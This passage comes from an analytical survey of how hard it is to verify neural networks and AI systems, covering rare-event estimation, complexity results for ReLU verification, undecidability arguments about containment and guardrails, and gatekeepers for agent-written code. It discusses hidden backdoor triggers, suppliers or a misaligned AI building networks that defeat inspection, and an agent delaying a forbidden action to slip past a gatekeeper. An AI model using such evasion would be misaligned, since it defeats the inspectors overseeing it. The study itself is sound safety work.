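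Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that the assumption tends to make estimates for rare outputs too high, while importance sampling often returns zero. The usual way of scoring the methods also hid some of their weaknesses, because it first adjusted the estimates using the true probabilities, which nobody would have in practice.

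Parulekar and Liu's own method estimates the probability of a rare event in stages. A one-in-a-billion event can be split into nine stages, with one in ten cases surviving each, and a few thousand cases are enough to estimate each stage. At every stage, the program keeps the patterns of internal activity closest to producing the target word and varies them to get new ones. This staged method was more accurate than the recombination method on the one-layer and four-layer models and about equal on the two-layer model. When the score heavily penalised underestimates, the recombination method could do better because it tends to overestimate. An auditor who fears catastrophe might prefer it for that reason. The staged method also relies on a fitted description of the model's activity, so its estimates can be wrong if that description is poor in the rare cases that matter.

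Researchers can estimate much lower probabilities if they understand a system's structure. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* gives the example of a catastrophe that happens only when three independent conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million, so that their joint probability is 10^−18. Observing it by direct sampling would take about 10^18 runs, but about three million are enough for a rough estimate of the three separate probabilities. However, researchers need to understand the system to know that the conditions are independent. If all three have the same cause, the true probability could be one in a million, which is a trillion times higher.

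The Center wants to replace sampling with estimates that a program deduces from the weights. This is easy for one neuron. If its input z follows a standard normal distribution, formulas give the average of max(0, z) as about 0.399 and the chance that z exceeds 6 as about one in a billion. Sampling would need about 21,000 draws to estimate the average with a typical error of 1%, and billions to see z exceed 6.

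*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) extended this to whole networks with random weights. Its method carries an approximate description of each layer's activity forward to the next, without running the network on any input. The description starts with averages and correlations, and finer corrections can be added for greater accuracy. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the method sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. According to the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, it also estimated, to within 30%, some probabilities 100 times lower than sampling could detect with similar computation.

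The method depends on the weights being random, because training creates specific patterns that such a general description doesn't capture. The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny trained models, includes one with 432 parameters. The Center would regard it as a major breakthrough to estimate that model's behaviour from its weights as accurately as random sampling does. Sampling is therefore still hard to beat for trained networks, even those far smaller than a VerticalCAS controller.

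The Center conjectures that a suitable estimate from the structure of a system can always at least match sampling. It had also hoped that some such estimate would always do strictly better, if only by a small factor. On 4 December 2026, Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues reported in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* that an internal OpenAI model had found a counterexample to a formal version of this stronger conjecture. They checked the counterexample in the proof language Lean and concluded that the stronger conjecture is very likely false in general, although they had achieved the improvement on several particular problems. Nobody has proved or refuted the weaker conjecture, which still has no fully formal statement.

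Even good estimates for trained networks would need a description of the inputs. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) lists this description among the things still missing. Current methods work with simple mathematical distributions, but developers know what people ask ChatGPT only from a large collection of examples. If those examples leave out the requests that cause failures, an estimate based on them can be as misleading as a set of tests that found no failures.

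## What worst-case hardness results rule out

Every complete verifier built so far runs out of time on some networks. Complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, gives a reason to expect this. If a sound and complete verifier for ReLU networks always ran in polynomial time, the standard Agarwal used for a tractable verifier, it could also be used to solve thousands of other problems in polynomial time, from timetabling to circuit layout. Nobody has found a polynomial-time method for these problems in more than fifty years.

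### A logic puzzle as a network

The link between these problems is 3-SAT, the version of SAT in which each clause mentions three bits. Katz and colleagues argued in 2017 that a program can quickly turn any list of such clauses into a ReLU network and a property that the network violates exactly when some setting of the bits satisfies every clause. In *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (2022), Sälzer and Lange found and repaired gaps in the proof and simplified the network.

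A single ReLU can check a clause. For the clause "a is 1, or b is 0, or c is 1", the neuron is max(0, b − a − c). It outputs 1 for the only setting that breaks the clause, a = 0, b = 1 and c = 0, and 0 for the other seven. Other clauses need only different signs and a different constant. If the outputs of a formula's clause neurons add up to 0, the bits satisfy every clause.

A network accepts fractions as well as bits, which causes a problem. If every input is ½, every clause neuron outputs 0, even for an unsatisfiable formula. Katz and colleagues had added neurons to exclude such inputs, but Sälzer and Lange showed that these neurons accept every value between 0 and 1. Their replacement uses two ReLUs per input, whose sum, max(0, ½ − x) + max(0, x − ½), is the distance between x and ½. For inputs between 0 and 1, this distance reaches its maximum of ½ only when x is 0 or 1.

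The network's output is the sum of these distances minus the sum of the clause neurons. With n inputs, the output is at most n/2, and it equals n/2 only if every input is 0 or 1 and every clause holds. The property to verify is that the output stays below n/2. For the single clause above, n/2 is 1.5. The input (1, 1, 0) gives 1.5, which violates the property, while (0, 1, 0) gives 0.5 and (½, ½, ½) gives 0.

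This recipe turns a formula with 100 bits and 400 clauses into a network with 600 ReLUs in one hidden layer. A verifier that was fast on all such networks would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly. It would also solve every other problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check, because programs can translate all of them into 3-SAT.

Finding a violation is a problem in NP. Katz and colleagues reasoned that anyone can check a violating input by running the network on it. Sälzer and Lange pointed out that this works only if the input doesn't have too many digits. They proved that whenever a violation exists, there is one of manageable length, because fixing which ReLUs are active leaves only a set of linear inequalities. Finding a violation is therefore NP-complete, meaning it is in NP and at least as hard as any other problem in NP.

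Sälzer and Lange proved that the problem stays NP-hard even for simple networks, including those with one hidden layer and one output, and those whose weights and biases are all −1, 0 or 1. The problem becomes easy if the number of ReLUs stays fixed while the rest of the network grows, because there is then a fixed number of activation patterns to try.

### Safe networks without short certificates

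Proving that no violation exists is coNP-complete. The class coNP contains problems in which a "no" answer has evidence that is quick to check, in this case a violation. In *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, Wurm (2026) proves that checking several other properties of ReLU networks is also coNP-complete. These include monotonicity, for example that a higher income never lowers a credit score, and non-interference, which means that a private part of the input never affects the output.

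If NP and coNP differ, as most complexity theorists believe but nobody has proved, then some safe networks have no short certificate of safety in any format that a fast program can check. Here "short" means no longer than some fixed power of the network's size. If every safe network had such a certificate, deciding whether a network is safe would be in NP. A fast program can translate any coNP problem into a question about network safety, so all of coNP would then lie inside NP, and the two classes would be equal.

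This limit doesn't depend on the prover's skill, search methods or computing speed. A cleverer mathematician or AI system may find a short proof that others have missed, as Beame and Liew did for multiplier circuits, but only if a short proof exists.

"Short" here means polynomial, so the result applies to infinite families of ever larger networks and gives no minimum proof length for a network with 600 ReLUs. It also does not show how common networks without short proofs are, or whether training ever produces one.

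Some questions about networks are probably harder still. A backdoor trigger is a pattern, such as a sticker on a road sign, that makes a network misbehave on every input in some set. Checking a proposed trigger is itself a verification problem, because the trigger has to work on all those inputs. Wurm proves that deciding whether a trigger exists, with its values drawn from a fixed list, is complete for the class one level above NP and coNP. Unless that class equals a lower one, neither the presence of such a backdoor nor its absence always has a short certificate.

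Wurm also considers faults in the memory that stores the weights. A network with no nonlinear steps is easy to verify when its weights are fixed. If each weight can vary within even a very small range, the problem becomes at least as hard as any problem in NP, and probably harder, because the unknown weights in one layer multiply those in the next.

### Questioning the prover

The certificate bound applies to a checker who reads a fixed text. In 1990 Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan showed that a checker who asks random questions can do much better. Their method, an interactive proof, works for every problem in coNP, including network safety.

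The prover first translates the safety claim into the claim that some formula is not satisfied by any setting of its n bits. Both sides then turn the formula into a polynomial that equals 1 at each satisfying setting and 0 at all the others. The claim is now that the polynomial's values at all 2^n settings add up to 0. The checker can't compute that sum, but can easily compute the polynomial's value at any single point, including points whose coordinates aren't all 0 or 1.

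For example, the polynomial a(1 − b) equals 1 only when a is 1 and b is 0, so its values at the four settings add up to 1. A dishonest prover claims that the total is 0. The checker asks for the sum over b alone, as a formula in a. The true answer, a, would expose the false claim because its values at 0 and 1 add up to 1. So the prover has to lie again, and answers "0".

The checker now picks a random number for a, say 7, and asks for the remaining formula in b. The true answer is 7(1 − b), whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 7. The prover is committed to a total of 0, so it has to lie again, perhaps by answering "0". The checker then picks a random number for b, say 4, computes 7 × (1 − 4) = −21, not 0, and sees that the answer was false. The checker misses a lie only if it picks a number where the true and false formulas agree, and two different formulas of low degree agree at very few numbers.

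For a formula with 100 bits and 400 clauses, the protocol takes 100 rounds. If both sides calculate modulo a prime slightly larger than 2^100, a false claim passes the check with a probability below one in 10^25. For practical purposes this is as good as a proof, but a record of the exchange convinces only people who trust that the prover couldn't predict the questions.

Most of the computation falls to the prover. To answer the first question honestly, the prover needs sums over all settings of the other 99 bits, and no known method computes such sums in polynomial time. An ordinary solver often has much less to do, because it can discard large groups of settings at once. Heule and colleagues needed 35,000 processor hours for their colouring problem with 3,745 numbers. This protocol would make their result far easier to check, but proving it would take far more computation. A prover who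 added up the protocol's terms one by one would face 2^3745 of them, or about 10^1127.

Another family of protocols, called succinct arguments, avoids most of this computation. Someone who has checked a very long proof by computer can use one of these protocols to produce a short message showing that the check succeeded. Producing the message takes many times as much computation as the check, but still far fewer than 10^1127 steps. The certificate bound doesn't rule out such messages, because they aren't proofs in the strict sense. A prover with enough computing power to break the underlying cryptography could forge one.

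### Narrow, repeated and noisy networks

Verification can be hard even when a network has few inputs. The networks built from 3-SAT have one input for every bit of the formula, but Bournez, Cohen and colleagues (2026) prove in *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* that verification is also NP-complete for networks with one input between 0 and 1 and four neurons in each layer, provided that the number of layers can grow. Shallow networks with few inputs are often easy to verify, as with Agarwal's 32-neuron example.

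Their construction encodes the truth values of all n variables in a formula as the base-4 digits of a single input, with 1 for true and 3 for false. The setting "true, false, true" becomes 0.131 in base 4, which is 1/4 + 3/16 + 1/64 = 29/64. Valid inputs never contain the digits 0 or 2, so there are gaps between them. A ReLU network's output can't jump, and the gaps give it room to change gradually between one digit and the next. Some neurons compute an error that is zero only very close to the 2^n valid inputs, and the others extract the digits one at a time to test the clauses.

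With one neuron per layer, verification takes polynomial time, because the output only rises or only falls as the input increases and has few straight pieces. Nobody knows yet whether verification is hard with two or three neurons per layer. Still, the hardness results show that having few inputs doesn't guarantee an easy problem. Hanin and Rolnick's much lower estimates of the number of activation patterns apply to networks with random weights, not to networks designed to encode a formula.

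Verifying a controller can be harder still, because it applies the same network repeatedly. In *Iterated Narrow Networks*, Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026) study whether a network four neurons wide, whose four outputs become its next inputs, can reach a forbidden region within T steps. If T is no larger than the length of the problem's description, the question is NP-complete. But T can be far larger than that, since 10^30 takes only 31 digits to write, and the question is then complete for NEXP, a much larger class than NP. With no limit on the steps, no algorithm answers the question for every network.

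Unlike the others, the result for large T needs no unproved assumption, because NEXP-complete problems are proven to have no polynomial-time algorithm. But the construction relies on exact arithmetic. It stores the entire memory of a simulated computer in the digits of a few numbers, and 32-bit numbers have far too few digits for that.

All these networks are carefully built, so hardness might depend on exact coincidences among the weights. If so, small random changes to the weights would make the problem easy. The simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear optimisation, behaves similarly. It is slow on some specially constructed problems but fast on average once a little noise is added to their numbers.

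Soltanalian (2026) tests this idea mathematically in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*. An adversary chooses a network with weights between −1 and 1, and every weight and bias then receives an independent random error, typically about 0.0005. Soltanalian proves that no sound and complete verifier runs in polynomial time on average over these errors for every network the adversary could choose, unless randomised algorithms can solve every NP problem in polynomial time. Most experts think such algorithms are very unlikely to exist.

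The proof uses two kinds of formula that are NP-hard to tell apart: those that some setting of the variables satisfies completely, and those in which every setting breaks at least a tenth of the clauses. Soltanalian turns each formula into a network whose largest output is one third of the number of clauses that the best setting satisfies. With 600 clauses, the largest output is 200 for the first kind and at most 180 for the second, and the property to verify is that the output never exceeds 190. By the paper's bounds, the noise changes the output by little more than 5 on average, and the chance that it changes the verdict is below one in 10^32.

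If a verifier were usually fast on noisy networks, someone could solve these formulas by building the network, adding noise and running the verifier. The gap also means that accepting an approximate answer doesn't always make the problem easier, since even telling 200 from 180 is hard in the worst case.

Hardness therefore doesn't require perfectly tuned weights. Each network in Soltanalian's proof is surrounded by others that differ from it by little more than rounding error and give the same verdict. The proof doesn't rule out that training rarely produces hard networks, because the adversary still starts from a formula and the noise is too small to erase it. Soltanalian does not claim that typical trained networks are hard.

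### After the Exponential Time Hypothesis

NP-hardness alone doesn't determine how slow the best algorithm must be. Even if P and NP differ, some 3-SAT algorithm might need only slightly more than polynomial time. For more exact predictions, researchers have relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999. Under this hypothesis, every algorithm for 3-SAT with n variables needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, for some fixed c above zero. Under a stronger version, c approaches 1 as clauses get longer, so little improvement on exhaustive search is possible.

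Both versions are false. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI published an algorithm that disproves them. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents another, which an internal Claude model had found ten days earlier without human input. Here o(n) is any function that grows more slowly than n. Cook notes in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (2026) that whether P equals NP is still open. The NP-hardness and coNP-hardness results for networks are unaffected.

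The improvement is slight. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) reports that the new algorithms take about 2^(n log log n / √log n) steps, apart from a constant factor in the exponent. If that constant were 1, the exponent would be about 0.97n for a million bits and would fall to 0.5n only at 2^256 bits, or about 10^77.

The algorithm offers no improvement in practice. The day after OpenAI's announcement, Szeider used the settings in OpenAI's paper to show, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, that the version achieving the stated running time just tries every possibility on any formula with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses. That number has more than 39,000 digits, and no computer could store a formula that large. Szeider also checked the statement that OpenAI had verified in Lean and found that it correctly expresses a somewhat weaker bound, which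 is still enough to refute the hypothesis.

A 1985 algorithm that Cook describes is therefore faster on every formula anyone could write down, even though its running time is exponential. For n bits, it takes about 1.618^n steps, compared with 2^n for exhaustive search. For 100 bits, that is about 8 × 10^20 steps instead of 1.3 × 10^30.

Growth rates alone don't determine which problems are feasible. A method that takes 2^(n/100) steps is exponential, yet it needs only 1,024 steps when n is 1,000. A polynomial method that takes n^20 steps would need 10^60 steps at the same n. For the same reason, a proof that P equals NP wouldn't necessarily lead to a usable verifier, and a proof that they differ wouldn't show that any particular network is infeasible to verify.

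The refutation removes the support for theorems that assumed either version of the hypothesis, including some about neural networks. *Computational Math with Neural Networks is Hard* (Feischl and Zehetgruber, 2025) studied programs that use a trained network in place of a complicated function and need its average value over a region. It concluded that, in the worst case, no algorithm can be much more accurate for its running time than one that runs the network on well-spread sample points, even if the algorithm can read the weights. But the proof assumes the strong version of the hypothesis, which the paper described in July 2025 as widely believed.

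The conclusion may still be true, since nobody has published a better algorithm for networks, but it now needs a different proof or a different assumption. The argument's starting point still holds, because telling whether a network's output is always zero remains coNP-hard.

*Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) covers two-layer networks with N neurons and d inputs. An exact check can go through all the activation patterns, whose number grows roughly as N^d. With 1,000 neurons and 10 inputs, N^d is 10^30. A method that took 2^d × N² steps would need only about a billion, so the running time depends heavily on whether d has to appear in the exponent of N.

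The paper translates the problem of finding a clique, a group of people who all know one another, into verification. The clique must have k members, one from each of k given groups. The resulting network has a number of inputs proportional to k, so a verification method that kept d out of the exponent of N would also keep k out of the exponent for the clique problem. According to Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, the standard assumption that no such clique algorithm exists is weaker than the Exponential Time Hypothesis and was not refuted along with it. So the exponent of N probably has to grow with the number of inputs.

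The refuted hypothesis had supported the stronger conclusion that the exponent must grow in proportion to d. Molter describes a hypothesis about cliques that would restore this conclusion too, but it was proposed only a few weeks ago.

Brunner and colleagues prove that many other existing lower bounds still hold, with slightly smaller exponents, if the Satisfiability Hypothesis is true. They recommend this older conjecture, from 1990, which states that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(n^c) steps for any fixed c below 1, such as 0.99. The new algorithms don't contradict it, because they shrink the exponent by a factor smaller than any fixed positive power of n.

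Their theorem also covers verification. Sälzer and Lange's network for a formula with n bits and m clauses has 2n + m ReLUs, so its size is proportional to the formula's. If the Satisfiability Hypothesis is true, no complete verifier can handle every network with N ReLUs in about 2^(N^0.99) steps. Better branching rules and tighter bounds may still greatly speed up branch and bound on particular networks, but in the worst case its exponent can't shrink much below the number of ReLUs.

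This conjecture may also be false. Most of the evidence for it is that nobody has found a faster algorithm, and the same was true of the Exponential Time Hypothesis until October. *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (November 2026) argues that the refutations make it more important to prove lower bounds that need no hypothesis, but says that such bounds for general computers are far beyond current techniques.

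### From "coNP-complete" to "longer than the age of the universe"

Verification is coNP-complete, but this result does not give a running time for any particular network. Claims that checking a large network would take longer than the age of the universe usually come from multiplying the 2^N activation patterns of a network with N ReLUs by the time each pattern takes, which gives the running time of one very poor method. For an ACAS Xu network with 300 ReLUs, checking a billion patterns per second would take about 6 × 10^73 years, yet Swisa and Katz's verifier settled most of its checks on these networks within an hour each.

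A hard class of problems can contain very easy members. Suppose a formula has a million bits, and each clause contains at least one bit that satisfies it when set to 1. Setting every bit to 1 satisfies the whole formula, which immediately gives a violation in the matching network. Safety can be just as easy to prove. If a million-bit formula contains all eight possible clauses on the same three bits, every setting of those bits breaks one of the clauses, whatever the values of the other 999,997 bits. Checking eight cases therefore proves that the formula has no solution, so the matching network is safe.

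Estimating how long a particular network would take to verify requires examining that network, including how many of its neurons are unstable and how quickly the bounds settle the cases. SAT solvers, too, succeed on many industrial problems that look hopeless by size alone. Large language models may still be hard to verify, but evidence for that has to come from attempts to verify them or from facts about their structure.

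Worst-case hardness matters when a capable adversary chooses the network. An engineer can reasonably ignore networks that never arise by accident, but a regulator inspecting a model from an untrustworthy supplier can't, because the supplier may have looked for one that defeats inspection. The same concern would apply to a misaligned AI system that helped design or train its successor.

NP-hardness alone is little help to an adversary who wants to hide a behaviour in a network. It implies that every fast verifier fails on some networks, but these may differ between verifiers and may be hard to find. The adversary also has to know which input triggers the behaviour, and the inspector must be unable to work this out. Worst-case theorems don't guarantee that anyone can create such networks on demand.

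Cryptography, however, depends on such problems. Wurm notes that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some networks can contain behaviour that no efficient inspection finds. A sound verifier still won't certify such a network if the property forbids that behaviour. An inspector who is free to reject a network can therefore require a proof from the supplier and turn down any network that comes without one.

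## Arguments from undecidability and incompleteness

Hardness results leave open whether someone with enough time could verify any network. Some writers argue that even unlimited time wouldn't be enough for sufficiently general AI systems. They treat such a system as a program with unlimited memory that may run forever, so it has infinitely many states, not just an astronomical number. Their arguments rest on theorems that Kurt Gödel, Alan Turing and Henry Gordon Rice proved between 1931 and 1951.

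### Rice's theorem

Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it eventually stops. If such a procedure existed, a programmer could write a program that runs the procedure on the program's own code and then does the opposite of what the procedure predicts. The program would loop forever if the prediction was "stops" and stop if the prediction was "loops", so the prediction would be wrong either way.

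Rice extended this result to almost every question about what programs do. Rice's theorem covers any property that depends only on a program's behaviour and that some programs have and others lack. No procedure can decide for every program whether it has such a property.

A procedure that could always tell whether a program computes squares could also solve Turing's halting problem, which is impossible. To find out whether some program A stops, we could write a new program that takes a number, runs A, and then returns the square of the number. The new program computes squares if A stops and never returns anything if A runs forever, so the procedure would tell us whether A stops. A similar construction works for other behaviours.

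Rice's theorem rules out a single procedure that works on every program, always answers and is always right. A verifier can avoid this limit by sometimes answering "don't know", or by handling only certain kinds of program. Agarwal's trilemma relies partly on the theorem and has the same limited scope. The theorem also does not cover properties of a program's text. A computer can easily check that a program contains no instruction to delete files, and this proves that the program never deletes one. The check rejects some harmless programs, such as those that contain the instruction but never execute it.

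Even tiny programs can be very hard to verify, although Rice's theorem doesn't make any particular program impossible to verify. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, describes a program that checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and opens a safe if it finds one that isn't the sum of two primes. The safe stays closed forever if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which Pérez-Acle describes as an open problem. The program would fit in a few lines, so the difficulty comes from a question about prime numbers rather than from the program's size.

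### Containing a superintelligence

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, apply Turing's result to an AI system far more intelligent than any person. They imagine a function that decides whether a program will harm people, given the state of the world as its input, and a controller that runs the program only if the answer is no. To show that this function can't exist, they take any program T and build another that first runs T in isolation and then harms people. The new program harms people if and only if T stops, so the function would solve the halting problem.

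A developer wants to check one AI system, not every program. Alfonseca and colleagues connect the two problems by assuming that a superintelligence could run any program on any input, and that its language includes at least one operation that harms people. Predicting what this system will do in every situation is then as hard as predicting what every program will do.

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge replied the following month in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). CSER points out that Pythagoras' theorem has a proof, even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. Engineers likewise reason successfully about particular programs, and can write them in ways that make this easier. CSER also rejects the assumption that a superintelligence would run arbitrary programs, because developers could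 build a very capable system that doesn't. A person with pencil and paper could in principle carry out any program too, but people choose their calculations for a reason. CSER accepts that complex AI systems may still be unpredictable in practice, and calls this a great potential source of risk.

Even a system that runs arbitrary programs can be provably safe in a particular respect. A web browser runs whatever code a page contains. If that code has no way to read the files on the user's disk, an engineer can prove from the browser's design that no page can read them, without predicting what any page will do. The proof works only because the harmful operation is unavailable to the program. Engineers can remove an operation such as "open the valve", but a system that advises people or writes software could do harm in many ways, and removing any single operation would not prevent them all.

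Alfonseca and colleagues define containment as also requiring the controller to allow every harmless run, so their theorem doesn't cover a controller that blocks some harmless runs too. They dismiss restricted programs and inputs as useless here because, they argue, a system able to help with epidemics, poverty and climate change couldn't work within such limits. This may be true, but they don't prove it. They also accept that approximate methods might reduce the error rate to any level above zero. That conclusion is much weaker than their title suggests, and much weaker than the headline of the Max Planck Society's press release, *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*.

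Busy beavers illustrate how hard undecidable problems can become. They are very simple computers that write the most symbols before stopping, among those with the same number of internal states. No procedure can identify the busy beavers of every size. In 2021, the best five-state machine known ran for 47,176,870 steps, and nobody had proved that the roughly 40 unresolved machines would run forever. In 2024, an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled the remaining cases and confirmed the record with a computer-checked proof. Whether a machine stops is undecidable in general, but people have now answered the question for all 1.7 × 10^13 five-state machines. The difficulty grows very quickly with the number of states, and one six-state machine runs for more than 10^36,534 steps before it stops.

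In *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2026) conclude from Gödel's and Turing's theorems that perfect alignment is unattainable for sufficiently general AI. They propose letting many agents with different aims keep one another in check. But undecidability means only that no procedure correctly sorts all systems into aligned and misaligned, which doesn't imply that every general system is misaligned. They also ran ten ethical debates between language models and measured how readily the models changed their opinions, but this doesn't test whether alignment is possible.

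### Guardrails and Gödel

Gödel proved in 1931 that if a consistent set of proof rules covers basic arithmetic and a computer can check the proofs, some true statements have no proof under those rules. Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), applied this result to guardrails, the filters and rules that keep a chatbot from answering forbidden requests.

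Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, assumes that a policy forbids some prompts and that prompts can have any length, so infinitely many are forbidden. A checker accepts a statement only if it is true and comes with a valid proof. Vassilev's theorem is that every such checker fails to accept some true statement about a forbidden prompt. Vassilev concludes from this that some prompts will get past any policy.

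The true statement in the proof has the form "every program that outputs this prompt is longer than n bits". A prompt that repeats one letter a million times has a very short program, while a long random string has none. Suppose the checker accepted a proof of such a statement for n = 1,000,000. A program could then search through all forbidden prompts and all possible proofs until it found a prompt with an accepted proof, and print that prompt. The search routine has a fixed length, perhaps 10,000 bits, and storing n takes about 20 more. A program of 10,020 bits would therefore output a prompt that was proved to need more than a million, which is a contradiction. So the checker never accepts such a statement for large n, although infinitely many are true.

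These statements are about how far a prompt can be compressed, whereas a guardrail has to determine whether the prompt is forbidden. A policy that forbids every prompt containing the digit 7, for example, forbids infinitely many prompts. Vassilev's theorem applies to this policy because no checker can prove how incompressible the long random ones are, yet a filter that looks for a 7 catches every forbidden prompt. The theorem therefore doesn't establish that some prompt evades every set of guardrails.

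Real policies are much harder to enforce because they depend on what a prompt means. Vassilev argues that language is so ambiguous that people can hide harmful intent in endless ways, and cites a large and growing record of successful attacks. These attacks are good evidence that current guardrails have gaps, but that evidence doesn't depend on Gödel's incompleteness theorems.

Vassilev also extends the theorem to chatbots that accept only prompts of limited length. For these chatbots, a finite list of all forbidden prompts would be a perfect guardrail. Vassilev objects that Earth doesn't have enough resources to check every possible prompt, which is again the argument from size.

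In its June 2026 announcement of the paper, NIST repeats the claim that there will always be a way around the rules, but its practical advice is modest. It advises developers to keep searching for prompts that defeat their guardrails, update the guardrails when they find one, and prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. The goal is to make finding a new attack take more resources than attackers have. This is sound advice for any system that takes input in ordinary language, whether or not the theorem applies to it.

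### Rulebooks for programs that AI agents write

Pérez-Acle studies a narrower problem, in which an AI agent writes programs and a gatekeeper decides from the code whether each one may run. The gatekeeper has one rulebook for allowing programs and another for refusing them. Each decision must come with a certificate that a computer can check in finite time. Pérez-Acle proves that the rulebooks can't correctly cover every program for each of three simple requirements.

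The first requirement is that a program never opens a safe. If a program violates it, a record of the run up to that moment proves the violation, so a sound proof system can identify every program that violates the requirement. But no sound proof system can prove compliance for every program that complies. The second requirement is that a program eventually answers every request. Here, no sound proof system can prove every violation or every case of compliance, because an answer to one request doesn't guarantee an answer to the next, and a program that hasn't answered yet may only be slow. The same is true of the third requirement, that a program's published output doesn't depend on a secret.

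For the first requirement, Pérez-Acle constructs a program that never opens the safe but can't be certified under a given sound rulebook. The program searches for a certificate of its own safety that is valid under the rulebook, and opens the safe if it finds one. If such a certificate existed, the program would find it and open the safe, so the rulebook would be unsound. The search therefore never ends, and the safe stays closed. The program is only a fixed amount longer than the rulebook's checking procedure.

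Anyone who knows that the rulebook is sound has now proved this program safe, and could add that result to the rulebook. The longer rulebook would miss another program of the same kind, so no rulebook is complete. But this construction doesn't produce a program that every rulebook misses.

Such programs seem to be rare unless someone writes them deliberately. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs with up to 24 instructions, of which 1.6% were unsafe, and tested them by running each for a limited number of steps. Even among the longest programs, a test of 32 steps missed only 0.2% of the unsafe ones, and no test of 128 steps or more missed any. But programs that an AI agent writes are not random, and an agent trying to get past the gatekeeper could delay the forbidden action for any number of steps.

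A time limit makes the problem decidable, because if no program may run for more than T steps, the gatekeeper can run each one in isolation for T steps and observe what it does. Pérez-Acle proves that no gatekeeper can always be right and always be much faster than this. A program can run the gatekeeper on itself and then do the opposite of the verdict, so any verdict that leaves the program time to act within the limit is wrong. Unlike the NP-hardness results, this bound doesn't depend on an unproved assumption.

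### Finite machines

A language model with fixed weights, fixed numerical precision and a limited context window is a finite machine. It accepts a finite number of prompts and computes the next-token probabilities for each in a finite number of operations. With enough time, someone could go through every prompt and every possible answer, so any property of those answers that a program can check is decidable, and Rice's theorem doesn't apply.

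Predicting a model's behavior can become undecidable if the model has unlimited memory and runs in a loop. The Noetic Engines blog post *The hard problem of hard alignment* describes a language model that imitates another program step by step. It writes a harmless sentence for each step and a sentence advocating violence if the program stops. No general method can predict whether such models will ever write the violent sentence, because that method would solve Turing's halting problem. The same applies to an agent that can store unlimited files or use tools with unlimited memory.

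But real agents run on computers with limited memory. A computer with m bits of memory has at most 2^m states. If it runs for 2^m steps without new input and hasn't opened the safe, it has returned to an earlier state and will repeat the same steps forever. So its safety is decidable too. With one gigabyte of memory, however, this check could take about 10^(2.4 billion) steps.

Finiteness thus makes verification possible in principle, though it may take a very large amount of computation. Pérez-Acle proves that a checker that is right about every program using m bits of memory needs on the order of 2^m steps for some of them, and roughly m bits of memory itself. This is a worst-case result, and particular programs can take far less computation to check. For example, symbolic model checking covered the 64-bit register in 33 rounds.

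The diagonal argument for undecidability needs a program that can run its own checker and then do the opposite of what the checker predicts. A network that performs a fixed amount of computation per answer can't run a verifier that needs more. So the argument doesn't show that a large verifier must fail on a smaller network. It is more relevant to an agent that has a copy of the verifier and enough computing power to run it.

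In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) argues that undecidability remains a problem even if AI systems are finite. He accepts that exhaustive search could in principle check any one fixed finite system, but argues that a guarantee for a general AI would have to hold on all possible finite hardware. He appeals to a 1950 theorem of Boris Trakhtenbrot, which shows that no procedure can decide, for every statement in a standard logical language, whether it is true in all finite structures.

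This too is a limit on any single procedure that must work for all statements. A proof about one design can still cover every size. In the earlier example of machines that share a printer, the argument that only the holder of the single token may print works for ten machines or ten million. Trakhtenbrot's theorem implies that some statements have no such proof, but it does not imply that the safety of a particular design is one of them.

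### Building only what can be proved

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, accept Rice's theorem and conclude that developers should start with components they have proved to be aligned and combine them only in ways that preserve alignment, instead of building an arbitrary system and trying to verify it afterwards.

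The main requirement for verification to be decidable is that every system reaches a final state within a limited number of steps. A neural network does this when it computes a single output. An agent that runs a network in a loop may not, but it will if a counter ends the loop after a fixed number of steps. If the input has L bits, a verifier can then, in principle, check all 2^L possible inputs.

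Melo and colleagues acknowledge that this is usually intractable and propose a filter instead. A program they call a judge checks each output and replaces any it rejects with a default it accepts, such as a refusal. Every output then satisfies the judge without anyone having to verify the network. As with Omohundro's gatekeeper, the hard part is specifying what the judge should accept. A judge that checks outputs one at a time may also miss harm caused by several acceptable outputs together.

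Guaranteeing that a program halts restricts what it can do. An agent searching for a mathematical proof may need more steps than its limit allows, and nobody can always know in advance how many it will need. A power-grid controller should run indefinitely. Its developers could make each control decision a separate computation that halts, but they would still need a proof about how these decisions affect the grid in the long run.

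Melo and colleagues also suggest giving the system a penalty for running time that eventually outweighs any possible reward. In an earlier version of the paper, *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), they say that such a penalty would reduce the system's capabilities over time. The penalty would also work only if the system pursued the objective that contains it, whereas an external counter stops the system whatever it is pursuing.

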